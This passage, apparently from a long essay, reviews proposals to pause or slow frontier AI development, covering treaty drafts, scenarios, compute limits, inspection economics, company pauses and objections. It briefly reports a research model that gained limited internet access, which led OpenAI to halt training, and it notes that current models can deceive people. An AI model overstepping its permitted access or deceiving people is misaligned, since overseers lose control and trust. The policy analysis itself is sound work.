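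Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which an agreement expires unless governments renew it. He also warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-total scientific consensus before development can resume, because waiting has dangers of its own. A harder problem is who should judge whether a system meets the safety standard. A national regulator can inspect a company's safety evidence without building AI itself, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. But an international body would have staff from rival countries, and American officials might refuse to show it the details of a new system because they would expect the secrets to reach China. Governments might then find it easier to agree on a pause than on how to end one.

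### Enforcement turns oppressive

Whoever controls the world's computing power would have great power over everything else. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj objects that people who see little downside to delay often ignore the mechanism they would need to enforce it. Carlsmith shares this concern. Inspecting data centres is fairly intrusive, but making sure nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would require far more surveillance.

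He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly and making their powers expire. Keeping the power to approve AI separate from the power to build it would also help. But stricter surveillance, which makes secret projects less likely, also makes abuse more likely, and long pauses need the strictest surveillance because algorithms keep improving. A pause of a few years that relies on monitoring chips avoids the worst of both problems, which a pause of several decades probably can't do.

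A pause could also fail for political reasons. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety, and a recession during a pause could make countries more hostile to one another. These risks are reasons to prepare carefully, and they count more against a hurried ban than against a rule governments have already tested.

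### What the proposals would do

The strictest current proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It would ban even training runs far smaller than those behind today's leading models, along with research that makes AI more capable or efficient. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to international inspectors. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force to stop anyone building superintelligence, including countries that never signed.

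AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips, companies train models only in audited data centres, and researchers work openly.

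The AI Futures Project has also suggested four ways for the United States to slow its own companies:

1. Stop improving the most advanced models for a time, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

2. Require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. A company that disguised other research as safety work would have to share the results with its competitors.

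3. Allow AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

4. Have outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and cap it at, say, a 1% existential risk per month.

It describes the risk cap as the best in principle but the hardest to run well, because companies would pressure the assessors and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

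In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not request a particular start date, length or end for a slowdown. Governments would gain the ability to slow AI and would decide when to use it.

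Amodei used the same phrase in September for a three-step plan. Anthropic has committed to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. In the third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. In November he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing.

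| Proposal | Length | Trigger | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Unlimited | The treaty enters into force | International inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Reviews every three years, but any member can block a change of purpose |
| Plan A | Superintelligence ten years later | Deal in 2029, pause in 2035 | Chip counts and audited data centres | Restart in 2040 |
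| Four US options | About a year unless other countries join | Roughly when AI can do all of a company's programming | Auditors inside companies | Loosen the limits, or speed up if China is about to overtake |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Left open | Left open | Asks governments to develop the tools | Left open |
| Amodei's plan | Perhaps a year or two gained | Now at Anthropic, later by law or agreement | Embedded evaluators, then legislation | Development continues throughout, with evaluators checking safeguards |

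The treaty has the weakest provision for ending the delay. Its agency can adjust technical limits by majority vote, but any single member can block an amendment. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and can still face attack if it tries to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to give up superintelligence forever, but under this draft one government could force everyone to. Letting a large majority lift the ban would reduce that risk.

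### What the time would buy, and what people would lose

The proposed delays differ in length partly because their supporters want to use the time differently. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment, so they want time to create more intelligent humans who can. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancement methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. He would rather use AI to automate alignment research, which could make a pause of a few years worthwhile.

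Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He believes a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time, unlike today's, couldn't deceive people or act in the world well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. The AI Futures Project also wants time for companies to improve their security, so that rivals can't steal the most powerful models. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would use its decade to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep decisions reversible.

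People would lose much less under Plan A than its ten-year delay suggests. AI would still reach the level of top human experts in 2035, and Amodei's forecast of rapid medical progress requires roughly that level of ability, not superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That forecast is very speculative, but it shows that Plan A's supporters do not expect people to wait in poverty until 2040.

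The treaty would postpone far more, because it stops general AI well below that level. It allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so how much it postpones depends largely on what narrow tools can do. The four US options would let companies keep selling existing models, and the first two would leave them more computing power to run those models. Reed reports Irving's view that society could spend years learning to use today's models better even if nobody trained new ones. This would reduce the economic cost of a pause, but it wouldn't help someone whose disease only a stronger system could cure.

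### What companies have tried

OpenAI has so far tried short pauses. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

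The September pause is good evidence that a company can stop its most advanced work quickly and use the time to fix a particular fault. It is weak evidence about longer delays, because eleven days gave rivals little time to catch up and OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance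 from regulators. A law that slowed every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

### How long a leader can wait

A country or company that is ahead can pause without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so during a pause they would soon run out of new things to copy.

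Gan turns this into a formula. Suppose the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months

A follower that is six months behind and initially gets four-fifths of its progress from copying would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If it did all its own research at a steady speed, it would need only six months.

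How the leader slows down matters as much as how long it waits. The next table shows the risk from both countries' AI if the follower keeps racing. It uses Gan's earlier scenario, in which the leader's AI alone carries a 75% risk at full speed. It also assumes that all danger ends once either country's AI surpasses the top experts.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
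| One-year pause with safety research | 29% |
| 5% of computing power on capability, 25% on safety | 41% |
| Research only with older models | 87% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% |

A risk cap, the option the AI Futures Project likes best, does worst here. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most powerful, which gives the follower time to catch up and build its own dangerous AI. The American government might reduce this problem by lifting the cap when China got close. But these results are still a strong reason to use a cap only as part of an international agreement, and to rely on a short pause or limits on computing power if the United States acts alone.

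### Why agreements get harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind. Gan finds that a two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, on the same assumption about when the danger ends. If the follower must instead get through its own dangerous period after the leader finishes, the risk is 79%, so a pause achieves little unless it leads to lasting safety in both countries.

Each country must also be able to respond if the other cheats. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A secret project that starts later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

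| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every country that cheats. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. If a cheating country has a 32% chance of being caught in time, which would restart the race, cheating is worth no more than cooperating. But as the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which makes inspections more expensive. After 18.9 months, they cost more than the agreement is worth.

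| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

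Gan used illustrative numbers for the value of cooperation and the cost of monitoring, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the same scenario, a leader that failed to notice the cheating and restarted on schedule after three years would still be first to build AI that surpassed the top experts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

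Greater danger can also make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan puts the scenario's own 80% risk of a race into the example, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race after catching a cheat. The follower knows this, so the threat of a renewed race doesn't deter it from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

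Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring, much more valuable cooperation or a limit on chips. Catch-up time shrinks in the model only because computing power grows, so freezing the supply of computing power would keep it constant. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty comes closer to such a freeze, since it bans research into better AI chips and puts chip factories under international supervision.

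### The case against slowing down

Barnett, who wants faster AI for the sake of people alive today, can cite all of these difficulties as evidence against a delay. If a delay is likely to fail, people lose the benefits of speed and get little safety in return. Amodei wants to slow down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Carlsmith also takes the fear of authoritarian rule seriously, and says that advocates of restraint have often been unwilling to admit the trade-off between restraint and this risk.

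Governments that are behind have another reason to object, because a freeze would lock in their disadvantage. In late November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe risked falling further behind without immediate action, and proposed raising its share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness reported. The American government has supported some safety measures, but they do not slow development by themselves. According to Amodei, the White House has called for steps similar to embedded evaluators and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

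The political obstacles are therefore large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that its proposed ban would work technically if governments adopted it today, but concedes that they lack the will. One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that politicians will come to see AI as the AI Futures Project does. If the American government did, this reader thinks it would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to regulate them. Irving is more hopeful, because fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow development. Carlsmith notes that governments can make enormous efforts once they recognise a threat, as when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

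He also has a good reply to people who would never slow down. If there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, they are accepting death in those cases. This justifies building the means to slow down, though not slowing down now. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a trial rule that companies spend 5% to 20% of their computing power on published safety research, while auditors learn to check how companies use their chips. Opponents can reasonably reply that governments are more likely to stop AI if they have the power to, which the AI Futures Project accepts and considers an advantage.
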